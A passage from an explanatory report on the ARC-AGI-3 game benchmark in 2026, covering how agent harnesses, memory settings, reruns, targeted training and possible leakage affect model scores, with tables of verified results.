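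This contrast supports the explanation about local effects and general rules more than the other five. Astra's notes contain what each control does, the current state and the right order of moves, which Opus 4.7 never put together in cd82. ARC Prize also observed that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If so, the earlier models mainly lacked understanding rather than the ability to carry out a plan.

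In one exception, from a test by Zeng and colleagues, a model reached level 5 of the game ls20 with an account of the game that correctly reproduced all 252 moves so far. It still took 233 actions to finish the level because it worked out the route by hand. When a search program planned the route, the system needed 65.

The contrast also weakens two other explanations for the failures, the number-grid input and the loss of private reasoning after each move, because Astra played well under both conditions. Memory still mattered, since Astra scored much higher when the software preserved its reasoning. Its shorthand may have helped by fitting a lot of information into the little memory it had. It is unclear from the logs whether Astra's notes helped because they contained a good theory of the game or because they helped it remember what it had learned.

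The comparison has other weaknesses. ARC Prize's examples for Astra come from s5i5, wa30 and tu93, while those for the earlier models come from five different games. It chose the earlier examples to illustrate failure and Astra's to illustrate success, so the models may look more different than they are. ARC Prize says other models have written similar but less precise shorthand. Astra may also differ from them in many ways, including its training, and its notes could be a result of better reasoning rather than the cause of its success.

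### Why logs cannot settle the cause

A model's written reasoning may leave out what led it to choose a move, or justify the choice after the fact. Readers of the logs also know the solution and how the game ended, which makes it easy to pick out one mistake as the decisive one. ARC Prize had people check its findings but did not publish how often they agreed with the AI tools. Liu and colleagues did report such checks, and found that 97 of 100 labels for when a player first understood a rule were correct. But even correctly labeling an error does not show that the outcome would have been different without it.

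To find that out, researchers have to change one thing and run the game again. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, automated this for AI agents in general. Their system proposes a cause for each failure and then tests it. They applied it to 1,244 failures on tasks from ten benchmarks. For cd82, researchers could similarly restart Opus 4.7 at step 6 with one added sentence explaining that the bucket's direction determines where the paint goes. If the model then won, the missing rule would be the likely cause of its failure. If it still failed, researchers could try telling it the goal or giving it a picture.

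## What happens when the software around the model changes

Several groups have tested how the harness, the software around the model, affects the score. They keep the model the same, replace the harness and have it play the games again. If the score changes by more than chance can explain, the harness caused the change.

### The Duke test

The Foundation arranged the first such experiment before launch. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) without seeing the others, then tested the harnesses on the full set. With Duke University's harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

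The Foundation concluded that scores achieved with custom harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, because success on games the harness designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

The Foundation says the harness's scores on seen and unseen games differed sharply, but the only two results in the paper do not support this. Both come from games the researchers had not worked with. The harness succeeded on one of them, tr87, but not on the other.

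ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a public list of mostly self-reported results, suggests that the harness carried over fairly well to other games. An entry dated 13 March 2026 from Alexis Fox and three colleagues at Duke, probably for the same harness or a closely related one, shows a score of 50.2% on the public set. Even if the harness scored 100% on the three known games, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. This is only a rough check, because the entry does not name the model and the team may have improved the harness after seeing more games.

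### Symbolica's team of agents

Symbolica published its 36% on launch day, also with Opus 4.6. Its harness divides the work among several agents that all run on the same model. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) describes an orchestrator that assigns tasks to four subagents called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver. All of them record their hypotheses and findings in a shared database.

The results varied as much as in the Duke test. Symbolica lists scores of 69% for tr87 and 0.22% for bp35, and says the system completed seven of the 25 games. All ten human testers finished r11l, but the system scored 4.8% on it, which is what the first level alone is worth.

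Symbolica compared its cost of $1,005 with the $8,900 that the Foundation spent on Opus 4.6, but Symbolica's figure covers 25 public games and the Foundation's covers 55 hidden ones. The costs per game were about $40 and $162. The scores Symbolica compared also come from these different sets of games, but this matters less because Opus 4.6 also scored close to zero on the public games with the official harness. Symbolica's system was also allowed more actions. It took 3,962 to finish the last level of tr87, where an official run would have stopped much earlier.

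The main dispute was over how much of the result came from Symbolica's engineers. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Chollet called the harness entirely specific to the benchmark. Symbolica's developers denied this, while other readers pointed to prompts in the published code that contained information about the challenge. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because Symbolica's toolkit for building agents is general-purpose, but the agent it built for these games had instructions specific to them.

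A later experiment gives an idea of how much those instructions contributed. Fox and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 as an ordinary coding agent, which can write files and run programs but has no subagents. The ranges they report imply a score between 21% and 27% on the public games, compared with Symbolica's 39% under the current rules. The same model with general-purpose tools therefore seems able to reach more than half of Symbolica's score.

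### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's experiment, published on 29 July 2026, made a much smaller change. It addressed two kinds of memory loss in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the history once it grew long.

OpenAI ran the games again through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, and changed two settings:

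- **Retained reasoning:** each request refers to the previous response, so the model can still use its earlier private reasoning.
- **Compaction:** when the conversation gets too long, the software condenses it instead of deleting the oldest part.

OpenAI's version limits length to 175,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes text, instead of 175,000 characters. The two limits are about the same because most of the text consists of grids, in which each cell takes about one token.

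With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says the model spent less time reasoning before each move. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Neither setting contains information about the games, so the improvement cannot come from human advice on how to play. The 25-point difference is also probably too large to be luck, if Sol's results vary about as much as GPT-5.5's. When Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 five times on the public games, their average had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, which implies about 8 points for a single run.

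OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting alone, so their separate contributions are unknown. The settings may also have helped for more than one reason. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the official harness both took information away from Sol and put it in a situation it had not trained for. A model from another company might lose less under that harness.

OpenAI tested only the public games and had an interest in a higher score. But the Foundation later tested a different model, GPT-6 Astra, on hidden games and found an effect in the same direction. ARC Prize also reports that, on the games Astra solved with both setups, the one with retained reasoning and compaction used 49% fewer tokens.

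### Writing each game as a program

Other harnesses give the model tools and a method. The best-known is Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, compare to the way a physicist works. The model goes through these steps:

1. It decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter, such as position or colour.
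2. It writes a program that takes a grid and an action and predicts the next grid.
3. It tests the program on every move recorded so far. If a prediction differs from what happened, it revises the program.
4. It uses the program to search for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal.
5. It plays those moves in the real game and returns to the program if something unexpected happens.

Suppose the model's first program for a game contains the rule that pressing "right" moves a block one cell. The test shows that the block stayed still on move 17, when a grey cell was beside it. The model adds the rule that grey cells are walls, and the program now reproduces the whole history.

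The search in step 4 is breadth-first. It tries each move on its own, then every sequence of two moves, then three, until one of them wins. If the program is correct, no solution is shorter than the first one it finds. These trials don't count as actions because they take place in the model's copy of the game.

Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores combine results from two rounds of runs. Zeng and colleagues first ran each game with Opus 4.8, or with Sol at its second-highest reasoning setting. If a game scored below 80%, they ran it again with Fable 5, or with Sol at its highest setting, and kept the better result.

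The high scores alone do not show that the program is what helps. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated the parts of a similar harness. All four of his versions use the same coding agent, which can save files and run Python:

- The **textual** version describes the game in words and writes short programs only when it finds them useful.
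- The **executable** version must also maintain a program that simulates the game.
- The **simplification** version also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The **verification** version must also reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and has ready-made programs for checking this.

Rodionov ran each version once on the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two reasoning settings each. The verification version always scored highest, sometimes only narrowly, and used far more resources. Requiring the model to write a simulator did not help in itself. With GPT-5.5, the textual version beat the executable one at both settings. Using a better model or a higher reasoning setting often made more difference than changing the version.

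With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, even the textual version completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The verification version still scored higher, and completed every level at the next lower setting too. The stronger model needed less guidance on how to approach the games.

There are now enough results for Sol on the public games to compare very different harnesses:

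| Harness | What it gives the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official | recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | earlier reasoning and a condensed history | 38.3% |
| Rodionov, textual | files, Python and a written description of the game | every level completed |
| Schema | a tested program of the game and a search tool | 95.35% |
| Rodionov, verification | a program that must reproduce every screen | about 99% |

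The rows are not a controlled comparison, because the studies differ in action limits and other details. For example, Rodionov allowed 1,500 actions per level, while official runs stop at five times the human baseline. Even so, Sol was clearly able to learn most of these games, which was not apparent from its results with the official harness.

### Keeping the whole history

Fox and colleagues tested the simpler idea of recording everything and letting the model search the record. After every action, their PRO-LONG harness adds an entry to a text file. Each entry contains the action and its number, the level, the attempt, the score, a summary of the model's plan and the resulting grid. The harness never shortens or deletes anything.

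The file can grow to more than 320,000 lines, far more than a model can usefully read at once, so the model gets the current grid and looks up the rest with code. It might search for every score change, or write a short program to find every click that moved a certain object. It then submits up to 20 actions, the harness plays and records them, and the cycle repeats.

The prompt is about 30 lines long and does not tell the model to simulate the game, but the model sometimes does. On level 7 of s5i5, Fable 5 wrote a simulation, replayed all its recorded actions in it and corrected a rule where the simulated grids did not match the game's. This is essentially Schema's method, which the model came up with by itself.

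The researchers compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log. On average, the log added 18 percentage points across three models. For GPT-5.5, the score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. They then removed tools to see which ones mattered:

| What GPT-5.5 could do with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| read files | 23.1% |
| also search for text | 27.2% |
| also run Python | 38.3% |
| also write and edit files | 41.2% |

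A complete record therefore helped little by itself. When the model could only read it, the model scored about the same as the agent that had every tool but no log. The improvement came from combining a full record with code to analyse it.

The model's own notes mattered much less once it had the log. Deleting all its saved files after every call lowered the score of the agent without a log by about four points, but PRO-LONG's by only half a point. Reducing the text the model could keep in view from 244,000 tokens to 64,000 did not lower PRO-LONG's score.

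The log helped most in games where the screen does not show everything the player needs. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks at once, PRO-LONG scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34% without the log. In sb26 and cd82, where the current grid shows most of the rules, the player did well with or without the log. This fits the prediction in *When the harness decides success* that forgetting hurts most when the player cannot observe the forgotten fact again.

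PRO-LONG also worked outside ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 played five consecutive games of NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Its best game averaged 24.5% on the researchers' measure of progress with the log and 13.5% without it.

With a stronger model, Fable 5, and up to 2,000 actions per game, PRO-LONG's score on the public games rose to 94.6%, at a cost of $1,500. Running some games a second time and keeping the better result raised this to 97.4%. Even if all the missing points came from bp35, the score for that game must have been at least 35%. The Duke harness had not helped Opus 4.6 on that game at all, so its failure there was not a fixed limit of this kind of harness.

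Strands Agents has since reused the design. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes its version, in which Claude Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games. The published code starts a new agent every time it needs more moves, so the model apparently keeps no private reasoning between calls and relies entirely on files. If so, retained reasoning is a good way to give a model a memory of the game, but files can also work.

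NVIDIA's AVO system, running Opus 5, reached 100% on the public set in August 2026, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA originally built AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips, then connected the same agent to the games through a new interface. AVO saves what it learns in a persistent memory, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent repeats itself or stops making progress. ARC Prize lists about 30% for Opus 5, but NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning settings and test setup also differed.

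### Reruns, tuning and hidden games

High scores are easier to get on the public games for several reasons. One is that a system can play a game more than once and keep the best result. When Fox and colleagues did this with five runs of GPT-5.5, its score rose from 41.2% to 60.1% with no change to the system. Each person in the Foundation's tests had only one attempt. Reruns add less to scores already close to 100%, as the results for Fable 5 show, so they probably explain only a small part of Schema's 99%.

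The score also depends on how many actions are counted. Fox and colleagues rescored the Schema runs that used the two Claude models and counted only the first 500 actions of each game. The score fell from 99.0% to 84.4%.

A bigger problem is that developers can study the public games while they build their harness. They can read a failed run, change the prompt and try again, without writing down a solution. This may be why Banwait's player did far worse on the hidden competition games than on the public ones.

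An experiment by Bedi (2026) shows how much it helps to know a game in advance. GPT-5.6 played the public games and wrote manuals for them, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. The result shows that agents can learn from each other, but it is weak evidence of how Gemini would handle a new game.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 all came out after the public set of games, so their training data could include descriptions or recordings of those games. This would affect absolute scores more than comparisons of harnesses within one study, because the model has the same knowledge with either harness.

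ARC Prize's community leaderboard does little to resolve these problems. ARC Prize requires systems to be general-purpose and reproducible, but normally does not check their scores. The leaderboard has 13 entries for ARC-AGI-3, excluding ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness". All are on the public set, with scores from 5.2% to 100%. The highest score before July was 63.1%, and four systems scored more than 80% in July. The leaderboard does not list which model each system used, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from better harnesses.

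Extra software does not guarantee a high score. The lowest entry is ARC Prize's own test of OpenClaw, an agent harness. ARC Prize adapted it to the games and gave it memory and tools for running code. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt. The system had made progress in Pokémon games without hand-made tools, but the leaderboard lists it at 20.5%.

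The Foundation has published conflicting statements about whether the public games are easier than the hidden ones. Its technical paper says they are, while its *Official Testing Policy* says the public set is harder than the semi-private set and that scores on it should be lower. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which supports the paper. Results from one model don't settle the question, and the difference may depend on how strong the model is.

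Of the harness changes described here, only retained reasoning and compaction have a published score on the hidden games. Symbolica, Schema, PRO-LONG, AVO and Rodionov's agents have scores only on the public games. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG and described the tools the model wrote, such as a separate program to predict enemies' paths in tu93, but gave no score.

The Foundation's rules partly explain the lack of results on the hidden games. The Foundation verifies outside systems only in exceptional cases, to save money and limit the exposure of those games. A system must also be open source, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. Strands Agents says NVIDIA has not published AVO's code, which would make AVO ineligible.

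### What should count as the model

The Foundation and its critics agree that harnesses raise scores. They disagree about whether a score obtained with one still measures the model.

At launch, the Foundation held that a future AGI should not need task-specific help. When a system gets such help, even if it is only a choice of tools, part of the credit belongs to the engineers. The paper therefore treats building strategies for ARC-AGI-3 into a harness as a form of overfitting, even if the designers have never seen the hidden games. It accepts that such harnesses can be economically valuable.

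OpenAI replied that every test, including one run with the official harness, measures a model together with settings that someone has chosen. It recommended testing with the settings used in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex, because these reflect how people use the model.

The Foundation's argument works well against Symbolica's prompts but not against OpenAI's settings, which are the same for a game, a legal question or a programming task. Fox and colleagues' harness is harder to classify. It also helps in NetHack, so it is not specific to ARC-AGI-3, but someone still had to decide that a searchable log would be useful.

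People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so letting a model keep its reasoning between moves makes its situation closer to that of the human testers. But ARC Prize points out that its testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. A model that can run Python has an aid they lacked, and its score is best understood as the result of the model and its tools together.

With a harness like Schema, the model writes a copy of the game and searches it for a solution, so it no longer has to plan the moves itself, much like a chess player who consults a chess program. But it first has to work out the rules from a limited number of actions, which is most of what the benchmark is supposed to test. In the ls20 run described earlier, a search program greatly reduced the number of actions without improving the model's understanding of the game.

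The line between model and harness also moves over time. The technical paper gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. The Foundation expected the best ideas from harness research to follow the same path. By July 2026, OpenAI already offered two such ideas, retained reasoning and compaction, as standard features.

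### Two reporting conditions

The Foundation changed its approach on 3 September 2026, five weeks after OpenAI's article. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, it said it would report results from two harnesses and label them clearly.

The **Standard harness** is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, that the Foundation uses to compare models. The model decides what to write in its visible notes, and only those notes carry forward. The Foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark with this harness.

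The **Provider Adapter harness** uses the features a provider designed for managing long conversations. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. The harness is meant to show how well a model performs with the memory its makers intended it to have.

The Foundation made a partial concession, accepting general-purpose memory features as a legitimate way to test a model but not custom harnesses. Its testing policy also keeps code execution and other tools off unless a run's settings explicitly allow them. Systems like Schema and AVO still belong on the community leaderboard.

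The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, but it may disadvantage a model trained to use a different kind of memory. The Provider Adapter avoids this problem, but the features it uses can differ between companies, so it is less suitable for ranking models. It also preserves private reasoning that outsiders cannot read, whereas the notes in the Standard harness are visible.

Having two test conditions also makes it easy to compare the wrong scores. In The Next Web article *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that many reports, including the publication's own coverage of the launch, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

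Those figures also show that her headline is an overstatement. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol with the same harness and the same hidden games, so the model clearly mattered. Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings also suggests this, although that score comes from the public games. The harness explains the difference between Astra's two scores, but not its lead over Sol, the earlier model.

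## Verified scores from April to December 2026

A verified score comes from a run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Between May and November 2026, the best verified score rose from below 1% to 100%. Most of the rise came in the eight weeks from 9 July to 3 September. The table shows the main results on the 55 semi-private games. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it replies.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
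|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% (about $10,000) | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (max effort) | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% (high effort) | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (max effort, $26,098) | 99.9% (high effort, $18,817) |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
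| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores from before September come from the earlier official harness, which was much like the Standard one. The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's account of the results the Foundation released on 4 December. The other figures appear on the Foundation's pages or in its posts.

ARC Prize's list of results gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and omits the harness, effort and cost. The highest score with the Standard harness was 81.2%, so the scores for Fable 5.2 (97.7%), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (99.1%) and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (96.4%) must come from the Provider Adapter harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.4% could come from either. The list does not meet a condition that Chollet set in response to OpenAI's results. In July, The Decoder quoted him as accepting different settings for different companies "as long as the settings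 and the cost are clearly reported."

### From 1.5% to 30%

On 1 June, the Foundation changed its prompt to tell models explicitly that their text would carry forward. The original prompt had only implied that a model's replies served as its memory. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT and Gemini models under that prompt often replied with only a move, such as "ACTION1", so their replies contained no notes for later turns.

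The Foundation did not retest the six models it had already tested, because retesting would have cost about $40,000. The early scores of GPT and Gemini models may therefore be too low. Anthropic's models did not have this problem, so their scores are easier to compare over time. They rose from 0.18% for Opus 4.7 to 81.2% for Fable 5.2 in about six months.

Opus 4.8 learned the rules faster than Opus 4.7 but still got stuck. In the mirror game ar25, it finished the first level in 24 actions, while Opus 4.7 needed 136. ARC Prize says that Opus 4.7 never put the mirror rule into words, although ARC Prize reported in May that the model had recognised the mirroring by step 4. In dc22, Opus 4.8 completed three levels and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, switching between five conflicting theories.

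Opus 5 then scored almost four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and finished five public games that no model had finished before. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the Foundation tested the model only at high effort because it had little time. Opus 5 might have scored higher at maximum effort, as GPT-6 Astra did with the Standard harness.

### The GPT-6 Astra results

The Foundation tested Astra at six effort levels with each harness:

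| Effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 per run allowed by the Foundation's testing policy. They cost about $358,500 in total at list prices. ARC Prize does not say who paid, but its policy allows AI companies to donate use of their models.

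More reasoning usually made a run cheaper. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but it is probably because better reasoning saves moves. Each move is expensive because the model has to reread a long history of grids. Astra costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes, according to The Next Web. If the Standard harness still had its July limit of 175,000 characters, at about one token per character, reading a full history would cost up to $1.75 per move, the same as writing 35,000 tokens of reasoning. Companies often charge less for text that a model has just read, so the saving per move may be smaller.

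With the Standard harness, the low-effort run cost less than the runs at medium effort and with no reasoning, and it had by far the lowest score. Astra probably got stuck earlier in many games and reached its action limit, so there were fewer moves to pay for.

Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. One possible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model works through the game in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may reason privately and lose that reasoning after each move. This is a guess, and the Foundation ran each combination only once.

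The best run, Astra's, cost about $342 per game. A game finished by a human would cost about $35, roughly a tenth as much, at the rates the Foundation paid its testers and assuming that 42% of attempts succeed, as they did on the public games.

### What 99.9% means

ARC Prize lists the score more precisely as 99.95%. Over 55 games, the missing 0.05% equals less than 3% of one game's score. Failing only the last level of a ten-level game would lower that game's score by 18%, so Astra must have completed every level of every game.

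At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6%. The missing 1.4 percentage points equal about three quarters of one game, so a single bad game could explain the difference from the best run. Each setting was run only once, so there is no good evidence that high effort works better than maximum effort with this harness.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave a score of 98.6%, while the published post gave 99.99%. The 98.6% figure matches the Foundation's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the high-effort run for the published post. The 99.99% figure is slightly higher than any score the Foundation published. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but the Foundation's table lists 62.7%.

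ARC Prize reports that Astra, in its maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This was a different run from the one that scored 99.9%. Before launch, the Foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it solved a game.

The official score barely reflects this advantage because level scores are capped at 115%. Without the cap, an AI that uses 51.7% fewer actions than the baseline would get about 430% for the level.

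### Why the harness changes the ranking

The difference between the two harnesses varies from model to model:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 |

With the Standard harness, a model has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need, so it may leave out a detail on level 1 that matters on level 5. Later levels count for more in the scoring. In a six-level game, a model that gets stuck on level 5 can score at most 10 out of 21, or 48%, even if it played the first four levels perfectly. If all the hidden games had six levels, getting stuck on level 5 in about seven out of ten games would lower Astra's score by 37 percentage points.

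With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and 35.2% with the Standard harness. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, most of the difference must come from how the harness handles the history, or from some other difference between the two interfaces, rather than from keeping the private reasoning.

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness, which is equivalent to six whole games. With the Provider Adapter, it trails by about 2 points, or little more than one game, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that they are little help in judging which of the leading models is best.

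The Standard scores still separate the models, but they partly measure how well a model takes notes for itself, which may favour Anthropic. In June, the Foundation noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others it had tested, tended not to write out their reasoning in their replies. Gemini 4 Argon now loses the most under the Standard harness and Fable 5.2 the least, which fits this pattern. But these models are newer and were tested with a new prompt, and four results are too few to establish the cause.

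### Models that still score low

High scores are still uncommon. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, is the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 5.8%. The September version scored 3.3%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. Some closed models also scored low, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.1%.

The Foundation has not published ARC-AGI-3 scores for many other open-weight models. For example, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at four cents per puzzle, but its ARC-AGI-3 column is empty. The cost of long games may be one reason.

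A model can score well on the older grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the AI company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%, though the two models may have had different harnesses. Similarly, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Opus 5 scored slightly less on ARC-AGI-2 and almost four times as much on ARC-AGI-3.

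### Better models and longer memory

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also used a new harness. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The new harness added another 37 points.

The split is different if the harness changes first. intenex, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, quotes an estimate from a note on the Astra scorecard that Sol would score about 30% with the harness Astra used. That would make the harness worth about 22 points and the model about 70. The estimate is rough, but the model accounts for more than half of the rise whichever changes first.

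ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but what made the model better is less clear. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics chips. Astra was also the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

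Scores changed much less on other tests. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same score as the model it replaced. Astra did better on long knowledge-work tasks and made fewer false statements, but did worse on some other tests, including reasoning over long texts.

The ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold with the same harness while the broad index did not change, which general progress alone does not easily explain. OpenAI may have improved a skill that these games need and the index hardly tests, such as exploring an unfamiliar game, or it may have trained the model for games of this kind.

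### Training on similar games

Chollet had expected companies to target the benchmark. Other commenters in the discussion that intenex joined quote him as writing in February that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it, as he believed they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. He expected a frontier model to master the games in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted them. Astra took just over five months, which he said was about twice as fast as he had expected.

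No company is known to have confirmed such training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, and describes targeted training as plausible because Anthropic developed the model after the games' format became public. The company could have paid people to label useful moves and mistakes in similar puzzles, then rewarded the model for exploring and finding rules. OpenAI's July article on its two settings does not discuss training on puzzle games. Google does not seem to have commented.

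The best outside evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

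Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Kamradt replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test how a model handles novelty, and that one weak result could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it scored far lower overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

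Kamradt is right that two puzzles are weak evidence. The difference in overall improvement is stronger evidence because it does not depend on any one game. However, that difference may exist only because the two benchmarks require different skills or score partial progress differently.

The ARC Prize Foundation said in *ARC-AGI-3* that it would focus on systems that nobody had specially prepared for the benchmark. It can exclude a custom harness, but it has no good way to tell whether a company prepared its model through training, because it cannot see what the model was trained on. The Foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, but recordings of good play cannot show where the skill came from.

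The ARC Prize testing policy relies partly on market pressure. A company that sells access to its models must earn more than $10 million a month from those sales before the Foundation tests them, on the theory that paying customers want models that are good at many things. However, a large company can easily train a model for both its customers and a benchmark. The Foundation also threatens to remove the results of anyone who targets the hidden games, but the policy does not specify whether training on home-made lookalikes counts as targeting them.

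ARC Prize does not seem to have published its own test for targeted training. It could make new games that differ in kind from the existing ones and run the same models on both sets. Much lower scores on the new games would suggest targeted training, if people found the two sets equally hard.

### Leakage from the hidden games

A leak would be more serious than training on similar games, because a model could memorise the solutions. Lukas Donkers, the game developer, told Push to Talk that AI laboratories "could just train their models on the games" if the private set leaked. Each verified run sends the semi-private games to the company's servers. The Foundation forbids companies to keep the data and turns off web search so that a model cannot reveal the games in its queries.

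There is no public evidence of a leak, and Astra's results make a leak an unlikely explanation. A model that had memorised the solutions should do well with either harness, since it would hardly need to remember what happened earlier in the game. But with the Standard harness, Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned.

OpenAI's servers also held few records of the later levels before the Foundation tested Astra. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored below 0.5%, so they can hardly have got past the early levels of any game, and even Sol reached only 7.8%. Those records could have revealed some of the basic rules, but not the full solutions to most games. This argument is weaker for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, because by then Astra had played every level on those servers.

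The Foundation watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. If the difference shrinks over time, companies may have had access to the semi-private games. This check does not work well for ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation's documents contradict each other about which set is harder, although Opus 4.8's scores of 4.9% on the public set and 1.5% on the semi-private set suggest that the semi-private set is harder. The difference also shrinks once a model scores close to 100% on both sets, even if nothing has leaked.

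The fully private set is a better comparison because the Foundation does not send those games to AI companies. The best entry in the open competition scored 72.56%, according to Faisal, so a system can do well on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games without the games leaking through a company's servers.

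## The prize money and the open competition

The ARC Prize Foundation awards its prize money through ARC Prize 2026, a contest for open-source programs, and does not pay AI companies for high scores. According to ARC Prize's overview, the contest's $2 million total covered tracks for ARC-AGI-3, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and research papers, although The Decoder's headline at launch presented the whole sum as the reward for any AI that matches untrained people on ARC-AGI-3.

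The ARC-AGI-3 track had $850,000, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* divides as follows:

| Prize | Total | Who gets it |
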